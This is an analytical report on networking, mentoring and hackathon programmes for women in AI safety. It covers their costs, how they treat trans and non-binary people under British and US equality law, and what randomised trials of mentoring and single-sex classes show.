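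BlueDot could find out which it was. Its events calendar keeps guest lists and sends feedback forms, so it could count how many women return and how many later take a course or apply for a job. These counts wouldn't prove that the events caused those outcomes, but they would be more informative than a headcount.

### London, Berkeley and elsewhere

The London evenings began on 7 August 2024 with a talk by Rebecca Gorman, who heads the company Aligned AI, according to *Women in AI Safety London Meetup*. LISA, the London Initiative for Safe AI, lent its offices. At the third event, in February 2025, Julia Bossmann spoke about AI governance and about More Light, a project she co-founded to protect people who report wrongdoing at AI companies. More Light paid for dinner, and 37 people attended.

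Some events focus on jobs. BlueDot Impact's *Workshop* advertised an evening with Successif, which advises people on moving into AI safety. Successif planned to cover difficulties that women in particular face, mistakes that anyone can make, and ways into technical, legal and policy work. Women who are already convinced that the field matters probably get more from this than from another introduction to AI risk.

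Gatherings in the San Francisco Bay Area are larger. *Women in AI Ethics and Safety Happy Hour* lists 157 people as having gone to an evening of drinks in San Francisco. In Berkeley, 98 people signed up to make flower bouquets at *Women in AI Ethics and Safety Galentine's*, named after a celebration of female friendship around Valentine's Day. MATS and BlueDot were among the sponsors. Both events also welcomed people who work on AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination. The wider invitation brings in more women, but not all of these 255 places went to women in AI safety. Some women may have signed up for both events, or signed up and not come.

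Women in Safety and Ethics (WISE) brings the same two groups together in several countries. It started in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris. By the time it opened a chapter in Washington, WISE had more than 200 members and chapters in Paris and London. Seventeen people came to the Washington launch. The London chapter began with a picnic on Hampstead Heath, where the organisers asked whether members wanted networking, mentoring or just fun. WISE had room for about 50 people and told applicants that including their job and LinkedIn profile would improve their chances. That helps keep out people with no interest in the subject, but it could discourage a student or someone between jobs.

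The London chapter then moved to monthly meetups. WISE invited students, researchers and anyone curious to one in March, and 12 people had signed up while registration was still open. A small, regular meetup may help a newcomer more than a picnic with 50 strangers, because she sees the same people again. The policy community has similar gatherings. For example, the consultancy Duco hosted TSPA's *Women in AI Policy & Safety Happy Hour* in Seattle in June 2026.

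Effective altruism has older meetups, and Wise dates the first ones for particular groups at EA Global and EAGx to about 2018. At EAGxCambridge in March 2023, participants had short one-to-one meetings and then chose a topic to discuss. *Women and underrepresented genders meetup @ EAGx Cambridge* suggested topics including career planning, impostor syndrome and the recent reports of sexual harassment. These subjects are hard to raise with a stranger at a conference, but easier when the organiser has already listed them. EA Berlin's *Women & Genderqueer EA Meetup* offered a relaxed evening for newcomers and long-standing members in June 2026.

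Online groups keep people in contact between events. Wise lists groups in effective altruism for women and non-binary people, LGBT+ people and parents, as well as several for people of particular religions. A mother who works on AI safety in a town with no local group could join two of these. It is difficult to tell from outside how active the groups are.

### A hackathon and other open events

Some women's events admit men. On the weekend of International Women's Day in March 2025, Apart Research, BlueDot and the network Women Who Do Data held a worldwide hackathon, a short contest in which teams build something or write up research. 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety Research* invited women and men to the Paris site and required no experience of AI safety. It offered participants the chance to work with leading women in the field and get advice from professionals.

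AISIG's *Hackathon*, from a group in Groningen that hosted another site, lists three tracks from which teams chose one: mechanistic interpretability, public education, and social sciences and AI. A team could study the inner workings of a model, make a game that teaches AI safety to beginners, or use psychology to explore how AI systems think. The second and third tracks let people who couldn't yet program a neural network take part.

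42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety* reports that more than 350 people took part in the hackathon worldwide. In Paris, 15 people in five teams submitted papers on subjects such as bias in CV screening and safeguards for medical chatbots. Most were attempting their first research paper. The hackathon gave newcomers a paper to show employers, which is a more tangible result than most meetups can offer. However, a paper written in a weekend is weak evidence of research ability, and there is no public count of how many participants were women or how many continued in AI safety afterwards.

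Other events feature women as speakers but are open to everyone. BlueDot Impact advertised *Panel & Pastries*, a morning event in London in June 2026 at which three women who work in AI safety would explain the subject to beginners. C2D3 announced its *Women in AI Security Workshop 2026*, a full day in November of technical talks, panels and posters for researchers of all genders. Such events can provide role models and, unlike women-only events, let men see women as experts, but they are less suitable for a frank conversation about a colleague.

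### What a place costs

The groups differ so much in cost that they don't need to be equally effective to be equally worthwhile.

| Group | What each participant gets | Participants | Known cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnify, 2019–21 | about six meetings over six months | over 300 | about $600 |
| Athena, 2024 | a week in Oxford and two months of mentoring | 13 fellows | at least $1,500 |
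| Epoch AI and FRI, 2023 | nine weeks of research in pairs | not published | $1,000 for those who asked, plus staff time |
| BlueDot meetup | one evening | over 30 | snacks |

The figure for Athena is a minimum because it divides only the $20,000 from Manifund among the 13 fellows. Athena also had a grant from a fund called Lightspeed, but Short didn't say how large it was. The money was for travel and for people who had worked on the project for months, so the full cost per fellow could be several times higher.

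MATS spends much more per person, between $30,000 and $36,000 on payments to each fellow and computing over ten to twelve weeks, before housing and travel. Magnify could mentor about 50 people for $30,000 at its early cost. If just one of them went on to do valuable work that she wouldn't otherwise have done, Magnify would have spent about as much to achieve that as MATS spends on one fellow, who might have entered the field anyway.

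Mentoring takes time as well as money. Fifty mentees with six one-hour meetings each take up 300 hours of mentors' time, or nearly two months of full-time work. That time is well spent if the mentors enjoy the meetings and would otherwise have done something less useful, but it is a considerable loss if they are senior safety researchers who would have used it to supervise a project.

Separate groups may also have to compete for money with efforts to change mixed ones. Wise reports that after EA Sweden revised how it presented itself, held workshops and offered focused career coaching, the number of women rose significantly, both at its national conference and among new members. Like Magnify's and Athena's results, these compare before and after without a comparison group, so the numbers might have risen anyway. But EA Sweden at least counted the women who came in, and a funder who wants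 more women in the field would need the same figure from Magnify and Athena.

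## Who may join, and where do trans and non-binary people stand?

Most groups for women in AI safety also admit some people who aren't women, but they differ on whom they admit. The broadest rule in use excludes only cisgender men. In Britain, such rules became legally riskier in April 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled that trans women are not women under the Equality Act. In the United States, the main legal risk is for employers that exclude men from something they offer their staff.

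### The rules in use

A trans woman lives as a woman but was registered male at birth, and a trans man lives as a man but was registered female. Non-binary people don't consider themselves simply men or women. "Genderqueer" means much the same, though some people use it more loosely.

Athena's first round was for women and people of other marginalised genders, but the title of its 2025 call mentions only women. birtes announced an evening on AI safety for women and genderqueer people. Magnify Mentoring has invited women, non-binary people and trans people of any gender, and Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute used the same rule for their mentorship in AI forecasting. No AI safety group seems to define women by sex at birth, but the last row of the table shows the effect that rule would have.

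| Rule | Trans women | Trans men | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Usually | No | Unclear |
| Women and other marginalised genders | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Women and genderqueer people | Yes | Only if also genderqueer | Yes |
| Women, non-binary people and trans people of all genders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Women, by sex at birth | No | Yes | Only those female at birth |

"Marginalised genders" is the hardest of these phrases to apply. A trans man may face hostility for being trans, but men in general aren't a marginalised gender, so he has to guess whether Athena is open to him.

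The best rule depends on what a group is for. The widest rule makes sense for a conversation about mentors who ask members out, because this can happen to anyone those mentors see as a woman. That includes many trans women and some non-binary people, and a trans man may remember years of it. The widest rule makes less sense for a session on how pregnancy affects a research career, which concerns many women and some trans men but not trans women.

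If a group aims to raise the number of women in alignment research, admitting a trans man doesn't serve that aim, because surveys presumably count him as a man. He may belong to an even smaller minority in the field, but that is a separate reason to help him.

A membership rule does little for safety by itself. Excluding cisgender men probably removes most potential harassers from an evening meetup. But the forecasting programme's rule applied only to mentees, so a woman could still have a man as her mentor. A rule on mentors' conduct, and someone to complain to, would protect her better.

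One reader of the forecasting announcement called "everyone but cis men" "a pretty vile policy". The comment gives no reasons, but one serious objection is that women, trans men and non-binary people differ so much that all they clearly share is not being cisgender men, so the rule can look like a judgment on cisgender men instead of help for a particular group. Supporters can reply that everyone the rule admits belongs to a minority in AI safety and may be isolated for that reason. That is a fair answer, but it would also justify admitting a man who is the only black researcher on his team.

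### Magnify's wider rounds

Magnify Mentoring has tried admitting such men. After its first two years, it began looking for mentors for an "unrestricted round", and it seems to have run at least one. It later piloted a round for underrepresented groups in general, such as people of colour and people from low-income households or poorer countries, and planned a round for women, non-binary and trans people two or three months afterwards. In July 2025, it again accepted people of all genders from underrepresented groups. By March 2026, it was recruiting women, non-binary and trans people once more.

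Alternating the rounds lets Magnify help a poor man without contacts and still offer women a round of their own. It could also produce rare evidence on whether separation matters, because women can join both kinds of round and the mentoring is much the same. If women in the mixed rounds rated their mentors as highly and changed their plans as often as women in the separate rounds, the gender rule would probably be adding little. The comparison would be rough, since women who wait for a separate round may differ from those who don't. Magnify doesn't seem to have published results for each kind of round.

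### What surveys reveal about trans and non-binary people

Published surveys give a rough idea of how many people in effective altruism are non-binary (about 4% of respondents in 2024), but very little information about how they fare, because the surveys often combine them with women. For instance, CEA reported that women and non-binary attendees at EA Global in 2022 together rated how welcome they felt only 0.1 points lower than men did on a five-point scale. If one in ten of that combined group were non-binary and the women felt exactly as welcome as the men, the non-binary attendees' average would have been a full point below the men's.

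Trans people are even harder to find in the data, because most surveys don't separate them from other men and women. There seems to be no recent survey of how trans people fare in the rationalist community, the people around the website LessWrong. If a trans woman left AI safety because of hostility, the statistics would therefore show at most that the field had one fewer woman.

Only seven or eight trans women and trans men answered Queer in AI's 2020 survey, too few to show what trans researchers in AI usually experience.

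Nobody seems to have asked trans members of women's groups in AI safety what they gain or lose there. A trans woman presumably wants much the same things as other members, such as a mentor and some company. A trans man may have more to lose. If he attends a known women's group, colleagues may learn that he is trans or start to treat him as a woman. Non-binary people can also be treated as women. Publicity makes both problems worse, and the EA Forum page for the evening that birtes announced named eight people who were coming or might come. An organiser could easily keep the guest list private.

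LGBTQ groups avoid some of this. A trans man can join Queer in AI, or one of effective altruism's online groups for LGBT+ people, without anyone assuming he is a woman. But cisgender men were the largest group in Queer in AI's survey, so a trans woman who wants advice from other women may still prefer a women's network.

### Should women's groups admit trans women?

People who want women's groups to include trans women argue that a trans woman lives and works as a woman. Colleagues who talk over women will probably talk over her too, and some may also dislike her for being trans. If a women's group turns her away, she has only the mixed settings that the other members wanted a break from. The campaign group Stonewall (2026) argues that exclusionary policies have already damaged many trans people's lives.

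The Women's Institute, a British organisation with local groups across the country, welcomed trans women for more than 40 years but decided to end their formal membership from April 2026. Its chief executive, Melissa Green, cited the law and announced the decision "with the utmost regret and sadness", according to The Independent. Her statement suggests that inclusion had worked well enough for the leadership to want to keep it, but members who disliked the policy may have left without saying so.

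People who want membership to depend on sex argue that being female matters in itself. Women share some experiences, such as pregnancy, that trans women don't have. Some women who have been assaulted by men will speak freely only if nobody male is present. On this view, women should be free to choose female-only company, just as members of a religion may meet among themselves.

A fixed rule can also be easier to apply. Until 2026, official British guidance was that service providers should let trans people use services for the opposite sex and exclude them only case by case. Sex Matters' *Briefing on the draft code of practice* (2026) argues that this approach ignored other people's rights and was unworkable. A volunteer who organises a meetup might well prefer not to decide case by case who can attend.

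But a rule based on sex still requires such decisions. It admits trans men, some of whom have beards and deep voices, and a woman who is uneasy around men may object to them too. British guidance allows a women-only service to exclude a trans man in some circumstances, but only case by case.

The strength of the argument for sex-based membership depends on what a group does. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, has a code of practice, *Equality Act 2010* (2026), that lists circumstances favouring women-only services, such as when women may have to undress or may need the service because of male violence. Neither applies to a talk on interpretability or a monthly call with a mentor, so the case for inclusion is stronger there. The case for a sex-based rule is much stronger in a small support group for women who have experienced sexual assault. A network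 that runs both kinds of activity could want a different rule for each.

### British law since April 2025

In *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers*, the UK Supreme Court ruled on 16 April 2025 that "woman" and "man" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to sex at birth. This applies even to trans people who have a Gender Recognition Certificate, which legally recognises their acquired gender. Under the Act, trans women therefore count as men and trans men as women.

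The Act still protects trans people. It forbids discrimination against anyone who is reassigning their sex, has done so or proposes to, with or without medical treatment. It protects non-binary people in this way only if they too are reassigning their sex, or are treated badly because someone believes they are.

The EHRC's code explains what the ruling means for services and associations in England, Scotland and Wales. The code took effect on 5 August 2026, as the Scottish Government's *Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2026) had announced. It isn't law, but courts must consider any relevant part of it. What a women's group may do depends on what kind of body it is.

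Under the Act, an association has at least 25 members and some process for selecting them, but it doesn't need written rules. It may limit membership to women and can then lawfully refuse a trans woman. It may also limit membership to people with any one of several protected characteristics, and the EHRC gives the example of a support group for lesbian, gay, bisexual and trans people.

The same principle seems to allow an association for women and trans people of all genders, because every member would either be female in law or have the characteristic of gender reassignment. Non-binary people who were female at birth count as women in law. Those who were male at birth and aren't reassigning their sex have neither characteristic, so an association that admits them may have no legal basis for refusing anyone else who is male in law. Magnify's wording might therefore need only a small change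 to suit a British association, although the EHRC's examples of combined groups don't include one for women and trans people.

Charities must follow extra rules. The Women's Institute concluded that it could remain a legally recognised women's organisation and charity only if it ended formal membership for trans women. It is introducing "sisterhood groups" as one way to keep welcoming them, according to PinkNews' *Women’s Institute vows to ‘find ways to keep welcoming trans women’* (2026).

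Events open to a section of the public usually count as services, even when they are free. An evening like the one birtes announced would probably count as a service if it were held in London. The rules on associations don't apply to groups with fewer than 25 members, groups that anyone can join, or informal gatherings such as a book club among friends. But organisers of any size, including these groups, have to follow the same rules on services when they offer something to the public.

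A women-only service must be a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim and must also meet one of six conditions. One condition is that a mixed service doesn't work well enough without an additional one for women. The EHRC gives the example of a gym that adds a class for women because few women come to its weightlifting class. BlueDot could make a similar argument for its women's evenings, which it runs in addition to mixed courses.

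An organiser who also invites trans women loses this exception. The EHRC considers it very likely that a service for women and trans women discriminates unlawfully against the men it excludes. The same people might lawfully form an association, so an organiser could face a claim for holding an open evening for them but not for running a club for them.

She could reduce the risk by holding one event for women as defined by sex and another for everyone, or a single event that is mainly of interest to women but open to everyone. The Act also allows "positive action", which means measures to overcome a disadvantage, meet different needs or increase participation among people who share a protected characteristic. Women's low numbers in alignment research could support such a measure. Trans people share a protected characteristic too, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept one measure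 for both groups.

Retreats raise another problem if people share bedrooms. The Act allows separate sleeping accommodation for men and women where privacy requires it. A trans woman may therefore be welcome at the workshops but have no right to a bed in the women's dormitory. Single rooms avoid this problem but cost more.

The code doesn't cover employers or professional organisations, so a women's network inside an AI company has to work from the Act and the Supreme Court's ruling without up-to-date official guidance. Howes Percival's *EHRC publishes revised guidance for services on single sex spaces*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the EHRC intends to revise its separate code for employers but has given no timetable. The firm expects that code to take a broadly similar approach to the one for services.

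The code may change. In November 2026, Good Law Project's *'Forced to live my life in fear'* (2026) announced that two trans women and a women's sexual violence support service were bringing a legal challenge to it. They argue that the code harms women's organisations as well as trans people, so this dispute isn't simply between women and trans women.

### Asking people about sex or gender

Any membership rule is hard to enforce. Under a rule based on identity, an organiser has to take people at their word, so a man could lie to get in. A rule based on sex has the same weakness. According to the EHRC, no official British document is reliable evidence of sex, because people can change the sex on a passport or driving licence, and a birth certificate may show an acquired gender.

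The EHRC advises organisers to rely mainly on stating clearly who a service is for. Organisers may ask someone to confirm their sex if there is clear evidence of a problem, but they should do so privately and remember that appearances can mislead. If doubt remains after the person answers, asking for documents is unlikely to be proportionate. The organiser then has to weigh the grounds for concern against the harm of wrongly excluding someone.

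A meetup of 30 people nearly always needs only a sentence on the invitation saying who may join. Questioning guests at the door would humiliate trans people and women who look masculine. A mentoring scheme has an application form, so it can ask everyone the same question in private. The least intrusive question would be a single box for "I am a woman, non-binary or trans", which doesn't reveal which applies.

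Organisers also have to be careful with the answers, because information about a person's sex is sensitive. British groups should store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. In some circumstances it is a crime to reveal that someone has a Gender Recognition Certificate. A volunteer who keeps members' details in a shared spreadsheet could harm them by accident.

### What American employers may offer

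The main US law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating by sex, race and other characteristics. It protects men as well as women. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces it, has recently applied it more strictly to programmes for women.

In 2025 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Justice issued guidance on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), *What To Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work*. They warn that employers may break the law if they limit an employee group to one sex or exclude people from mentoring, training or fellowships because of their sex. Separating men and women for training can be unlawful even if both get the same content.

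Littler's *EEOC and Department of Justice Issue Technical Assistance on DEI* reports that a longer EEOC question-and-answer document also covers groups that receive company time, premises or encouragement. Epstein Becker Green's *EEOC Joins Forces with DOJ to Double Down on Opposition to DEI* quotes the EEOC's conclusion that Title VII contains no "diversity interest" exception. This is the agency's reading of the law, and courts may disagree.

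A lawsuit over a women's networking event may test that reading. In September 2024, Coca-Cola Beverages Northeast, a bottling company, invited female employees to a two-day event at a casino resort in Connecticut. The EEOC, which announced the suit in February 2026, says the company excused them from their normal duties with full pay and invited no men (EEOC, 2026). The company replied that women were clearly underrepresented in its workforce and that Title VII permits modest steps to correct this, HR Dive reports.

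The EEOC answered in May that the event had harmed the men it left out, according to Law360's *US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Coca-Cola Beverages Northeast, Inc* (2026). The Democratic Women's Caucus (2026), a group of members of Congress, had defended such events, arguing that the government shouldn't penalise women for supporting one another's careers or deter employers from helping them in good faith. There seems to have been no ruling by late 2026.

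An AI company in San Francisco can reduce the risk by opening its women's network to all employees. It also then doesn't have to decide whether a trans woman is eligible. The meetings can still be about women's careers, and probably few men will come. But women may speak less freely about a colleague's behaviour if he or his friends could be in the room.

Independent meetups differ because Title VII mainly governs employers. Volunteers who arrange a women's dinner in Berkeley after work aren't offering anyone a benefit of employment. But if an AI company paid only its female staff to attend during working hours, that would look much like the bottling company's event. State laws on businesses open to the public may also apply.

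The law on fellowships is less clear. Title VII protects interns and participants in training programmes as well as employees. An AI safety organisation that repeated the 2023 forecasting mentorship today, with its $1,000 payments and its rule against cisgender men, would be at greater risk of a complaint than in 2023. An independent charity that employs nobody in the programme would probably be at less risk.

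In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being transgender violates Title VII, but the EEOC has stepped back from investigating trans workers' complaints. Law360's *Challenge To 'Troubling' EEOC Trans Bias Shift Dismissed* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in Maryland called this change "deeply troubling" but dismissed a lawsuit against it as outside the court's power. *Christian Employers Can Now Discriminate Against Trans People* (Covert, 2026) reports that a later settlement permanently bars the agency from investigating members of the Christian Employers Alliance for gender identity discrimination.

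Trans workers can still sue, though they must first file a charge with the EEOC. In October 2026 a judge allowed a transgender former employee of the EEOC itself to proceed with a claim that the agency had maintained a hostile work environment (Golden, 2026, *Transgender former EEOC employee may proceed with bias lawsuit, judge says*). A trans researcher at an AI company may also need her own lawyer, and a group that can recommend one would give her more practical help than a broadly worded membership rule.

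## Do such groups keep women in a field? What controlled studies show

In two randomised trials, mentoring helped women get technology jobs in Poland and stay in academic economics. It is less certain that the mentor has to be a woman, and even less certain that men have to be absent. Nobody seems to have run such a trial in AI safety, where one round of a typical women's fellowship has too few participants for a trial to detect even a large effect.

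### Why a lottery is necessary

We can't tell from participants' later careers alone how much a mentoring programme helped them, because keen women are more likely to apply and the programme may then choose the strongest of them. A randomised trial avoids this problem by giving out places to applicants by lottery. The applicants who miss out are then, on average, as keen and able as those who get a place. If both groups are large enough, a big difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme.

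*Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022, revised January 2026) measures both the selection effect and the effect of mentoring. The Polish organisation Dare IT pairs women who have technical skills but no technology job with women who work in the industry. For the round that began in January 2022, 151 mentors each chose two applicants, and a lottery gave one of the two a place. About thirteen months after applying, 52% of the women who got a place had a technology job, compared with 43% of those who lost the lottery and 19% of the applicants whom no mentor had chosen.

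If Dare IT had compared its mentees with the applicants whom the mentors passed over, it would have found a gap of 33 percentage points. Of these, 24 points arose because the mentors had picked women with better prospects, and only nine were an effect of the programme. Selection may inflate the placement figures of AI safety fellowships in the same way.

### Trials of mentoring

The women in the Polish trial had about seven years of work experience on average, and nearly half were over 30. They met their mentors every week for four months. The nine-point effect leaves out women whose LinkedIn profiles gave only the year they started a job. In the main estimate, which includes them, 61% of the winners and 46% of the losers had a technology job after twelve months. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 26 points.

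About half of the gain came from women who would otherwise have taken a job outside technology. Of the winners, 4% took such a job, compared with 12% of the losers. Mentors may have persuaded some women to hold out for the work they wanted. The mentors also seem to have introduced the women to people, because winners ended up with about 53 more LinkedIn connections than losers, who had around 225.

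Mothers gained most from mentoring. Among mothers, 59% of those offered mentoring found a technology job, compared with 24% of those who weren't. Among women without children, the shares were 60% and 53%. These subgroup results are less reliable than the overall result, because the trial included fewer than 80 mothers and Athey and Palikot looked at several characteristics, some of which might show a gap by chance.

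If the pattern is real, though, placement figures can be very misleading. A programme for mothers and one for women without children would both have reported that about 60% of participants found technology jobs, but the first would have caused more than half of those job placements and the second about one in eight.

Mentors with management experience raised their mentees' employment by 26 percentage points, while other mentors made no measurable difference. The managers also chose women with weaker prospects. Among candidates who lost the draw, 38% of those chosen by managers found technology jobs anyway, compared with 55% of those chosen by other mentors. An AI safety fellowship that picks the most impressive applicants may therefore achieve less than one that picks able women who lack contacts, even if its alumni look more successful.

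Dare IT also tested an online programme without mentors. It set participants six practical assignments, leading to a piece of work they could show employers, such as a design for a mobile app. The programme cost about $15 per person. A lottery again decided who got in, and a year later 38% of those admitted had technology jobs, compared with 27% of those turned away. More than a fifth of those admitted never handed in an assignment, so the effect on those who did the work was probably larger.

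The two programmes seem to have helped different women. The online programme raised employment by 28 percentage points among women with less than five years' work experience and had no measurable effect on the rest. Mentoring raised it by 20 points among women with more than five years' experience and had no measurable effect on the less experienced. The experienced women may already have had work to show employers but known few people in technology. In AI safety, a finished project may help a recent graduate more than a mentor would, while a 35-year-old engineer may benefit more from the mentor.

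The other trial bears more directly on retention, because the women in it already worked in the field. It tested CeMENT, a two-day workshop for junior women economists. Small groups of four or five participants and one or two senior women from the same research area spend about an hour on each participant's work. The workshop also includes panels on publishing, grants, tenure and family life. In *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020) followed 365 women who had applied across six rounds between 2004 and 2014. Lotteries within each research area had given 202 of them a place.

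By autumn 2018, the workshop had raised the chance of having a tenured or tenure-track job by 11 percentage points. About 74% of all the women in the trial had such a job. The workshop had lowered the chance of working outside universities by 9.5 points and raised the chance of having tenure at one of the world's top 50 economics departments by 9 points. Only 13% of the women had tenure at one of those departments.

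The CeMENT workshop did not raise participants' chance of having tenure somewhere. They were more likely to have tenure at highly ranked departments but less likely to have it at unranked ones. The extra women who stayed on the academic career path must therefore have been mostly untenured, and some may have left later. CeMENT clearly delayed departures, but it is too early to say how many it prevented.

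Of the 163 losers, 42 applied again and 28 eventually attended. Ginther and colleagues kept these women in the losers' group, then scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect of attending. Before this scaling, the gap in tenure-track and tenured jobs was probably about nine points rather than 11.

Early results were even stronger. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) reported that five years after the first workshop, participants had three more publications and 0.4 more grants than applicants who did not get a place. Across all six rounds, the advantage before tenure was only 1.6 publications and 0.15 grants, and the difference in grants could be due to chance. The two counts cover different periods, but funders should still expect a programme's later rounds to do less well than a successful first one.

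The two days surprisingly affected careers years later. Publications and grants seem to explain a third to a half of the effect on tenure at top departments. The rest may come from contacts, since many participants stayed in touch and advised one another for years.

Both trials tested programmes in which every mentor and every mentee was a woman. They are good evidence that such programmes can work as a whole, but they can't show whether senior men would have been equally effective mentors, or whether the programmes would still have worked if the groups had included men.

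### Does the mentor have to be a woman?

An experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared female and male mentors for 150 women who started engineering courses between 2011 and 2014. Researchers randomly assigned 52 of them a female mentor, 51 a male mentor and 47 no mentor. The mentors were older engineering students, and most pairs met about four times during the first year. The new students had signed up for a study of success in engineering without knowing that it involved mentoring, so interest in a mentor can't have affected who joined.

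The first results, published in 2017, covered the early part of the course. *Female peer mentors early in college have lasting positive impacts* (Wu, Thiem and Dasgupta, 2022) follows the same women until a year after graduation.

| Outcome | No mentor | Male mentor | Female mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in engineering after the first year | 89% | 82% | 100% |
| Engineering internship during college | 61% | 65% | 82% |
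| Degree in engineering | 66% | 71% | 79% |
| Degree in any science, technology, engineering or mathematics subject | 81% | 78% | 92% |

A male mentor seems to have made little difference. Women with a female mentor did best on every outcome except grades, and their confidence and motivation held steady while the other women's declined. Their grades were no better, so learning more engineering probably isn't why they stayed.

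But each group had only about 50 women, so most of these gaps are uncertain. The difference in engineering degrees could easily be due to chance. Women with female mentors were more likely to finish with a scientific or technical degree than the other two groups combined, but the gap between them and the women without mentors (92% against 81%) could also be due to chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and call for larger studies.

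Some of the women with female mentors had left engineering for computer science, mathematics, chemistry or biology. That is a good result if the goal is more women in science, but AI safety would lose a woman who left to make chatbots faster. The closest comparison with staying in AI safety is therefore earning an engineering degree, and the experiment was inconclusive on that outcome.

The women may also have been better mentors for reasons other than their gender. There were only 32 female and 26 male mentors, and nobody recorded how well the mentors themselves were doing. If more of the female mentors had held internships, for instance, they could have given better advice on getting one.

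Brief contact with successful women can affect what students choose to study. For *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, Porter and Serra arranged for two women who had studied economics at Southern Methodist University in Dallas to visit four of its ten introductory economics classes in spring 2016. Each woman spoke about her career for about 15 minutes. The visits raised the share of women who went on to major in economics by 8 percentage points, from a baseline of 9%, but had no effect on men. The additional economics majors came mainly from the humanities rather than from other male-dominated subjects.

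Porter and Serra randomly chose the four classes that got visits, but with only ten classes, the two groups could still differ by chance. The visited classes had fewer women, more first-year students and slightly lower grades. To account for this, Porter and Serra compared the change since 2015 in the visited classes with the change in the others. This removes lasting differences between the classes, but not differences that arose in only one year.

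No men gave talks, so the result can't show that the speakers' gender mattered. Two female students had picked the speakers from a shortlist of ten men and eight women, partly for their charisma, and equally charismatic men might have persuaded some women too. The talks didn't discuss gender, and men sat in the same classes. An AI safety group could copy the idea by sending two good speakers to a university course, without holding a women-only event. But this is evidence about recruitment, and such talks may do nothing to keep researchers who are thinking of leaving the field.

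The Polish and American results support different choices of mentor when senior women are scarce, as they are in AI safety. In Poland, junior mentors had no measurable effect, which favours choosing senior ones. In Massachusetts, older students worked well as mentors, but only if they were women. No trial seems to have compared a senior man with a junior woman. An AI safety programme could give each fellow a senior researcher to supervise her project and a junior woman to tell her what the field is like.

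### Does it help to keep men out?

The best evidence for all-women settings comes from the University of Essex. Booth, Cardona Sosa and Nolen, in *Do single-sex classes affect academic achievement?*, studied 570 students, 202 of them women, who started an introductory economics course in October 2010. The university assigned them to all-female, all-male or mixed classes by registration number, which was close to random. Everyone attended the same lectures, and only one hour of teaching a week differed, about 8% of their first-year teaching.

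Women in the all-female classes were about 7 percentage points more likely to pass the course. In the mixed classes, 87% of students passed. Women in the all-female classes also attended more often and were more likely to hand in all their coursework. The all-male classes had no clear effect on men. Female teachers can't explain the result, because women taught only two of the seven all-female classes and eight of the 19 mixed ones.

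By graduation, the women from all-female classes were 28 percentage points more likely to have a first or upper-second-class degree. An effect that large is hard to believe, because the classes had met for only one hour a week and ended two years earlier, and the effect on the pass rate of the course itself was only a quarter as large. The classes did let some women continue who would otherwise have failed the first year, but that can explain only a small part of the gap. With 123 women in all-female classes and 79 in mixed ones, chance may have inflated the gap.

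Only the weaker students seem to have benefited in the first year. Women whose background and test scores predicted a mark above 50% did about as well in either kind of class, and the all-female classes produced no clear increase in top marks. The all-female classes helped some students get through a course they had already chosen, but an earlier version of the study, *Do Single-Sex Classes Affect Exam Scores?* (Booth, Cardona Sosa and Nolen, 2013), found that they didn't make women more likely to choose technical courses later.

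Research on schools is less favourable. In 2014, Erin Pahlke, Janet Hyde and Carlie Allison combined 184 studies of more than 1.6 million pupils and concluded that single-sex education doesn't teach girls or boys any better than mixed education, according to ScienceBlog's *Single-sex education unlikely to offer advantage over coed schools*. Some weaker studies had shown an advantage. But pupils at single-sex schools often have a different family background, as Hyde's university, UW-Madison, explained, and the advantage disappeared in the 57 studies that better accounted for such differences. Single-sex classes within mixed schools had no significant benefit either.

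The school results don't refute the Essex ones, since girls aren't usually a small minority in a mixed school, while women were about 30% of the mixed economics classes. An all-female class may matter more where women would otherwise be outnumbered. Still, one experiment with seven all-female classes is weak evidence compared with dozens of studies that found no effect.

Women may need other women in their group, but not the absence of men. In *Female peers in small work groups enhance women's motivation*, Dasgupta, Scircle and Hunsinger (2015) put female engineering students into small teams with different shares of women. According to Science News' *Women in engineering engage best with gender parity*, women who were alone among men, especially first-year students, were more likely to see the upcoming task as a threat. They felt more confident with at least one other woman on the team.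 They were also more inclined to continue in engineering when women made up half or three quarters of the team, but they spoke up more only when women made up three quarters.

That experiment measured feelings, plans and talk, not whether anyone stayed in engineering. A woman may say less in a meeting full of men and still come to the next one, which would fit the attendance records from EA London. If a group wants women to speak more, it could put several women on the same team instead of placing one on each team, though some teams would then have no women.

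Long-term isolation may do more damage. In *Nevertheless She Persisted?*, Bostwick and Weinberg (2018) studied doctoral students in science and engineering. Within each department, the number of women varied almost at random from one year group to the next. Women who started with no other woman in their year were 11.9 percentage points less likely than their male counterparts to graduate within six years. The students weren't randomly assigned to year groups, but they were adults who worked in the same place for years, much like the only woman on an AI safety team. The result suggests that adding one more woman to such a team could help, whether or not the women ever meet without men.

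### How far the results carry to AI safety

The Polish trial is the closest match in age, length and purpose, because many of the women were changing career in their thirties. But Poland's technology sector employed 250,000 people and was growing quickly, whereas AI safety had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. A mentor in AI safety may know of only two or three suitable openings, while a mentor in Warsaw could introduce a woman to a dozen companies that were hiring.

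A small job market also makes a trial harder to interpret. Suppose 13 winners and 13 losers apply for the same 13 jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get six or seven. If the fellowship makes the winners more attractive to employers, they might get nine and the losers four. The trial would show a large effect, with 69% of winners and 31% of losers getting jobs, but the field would have hired 13 people either way.

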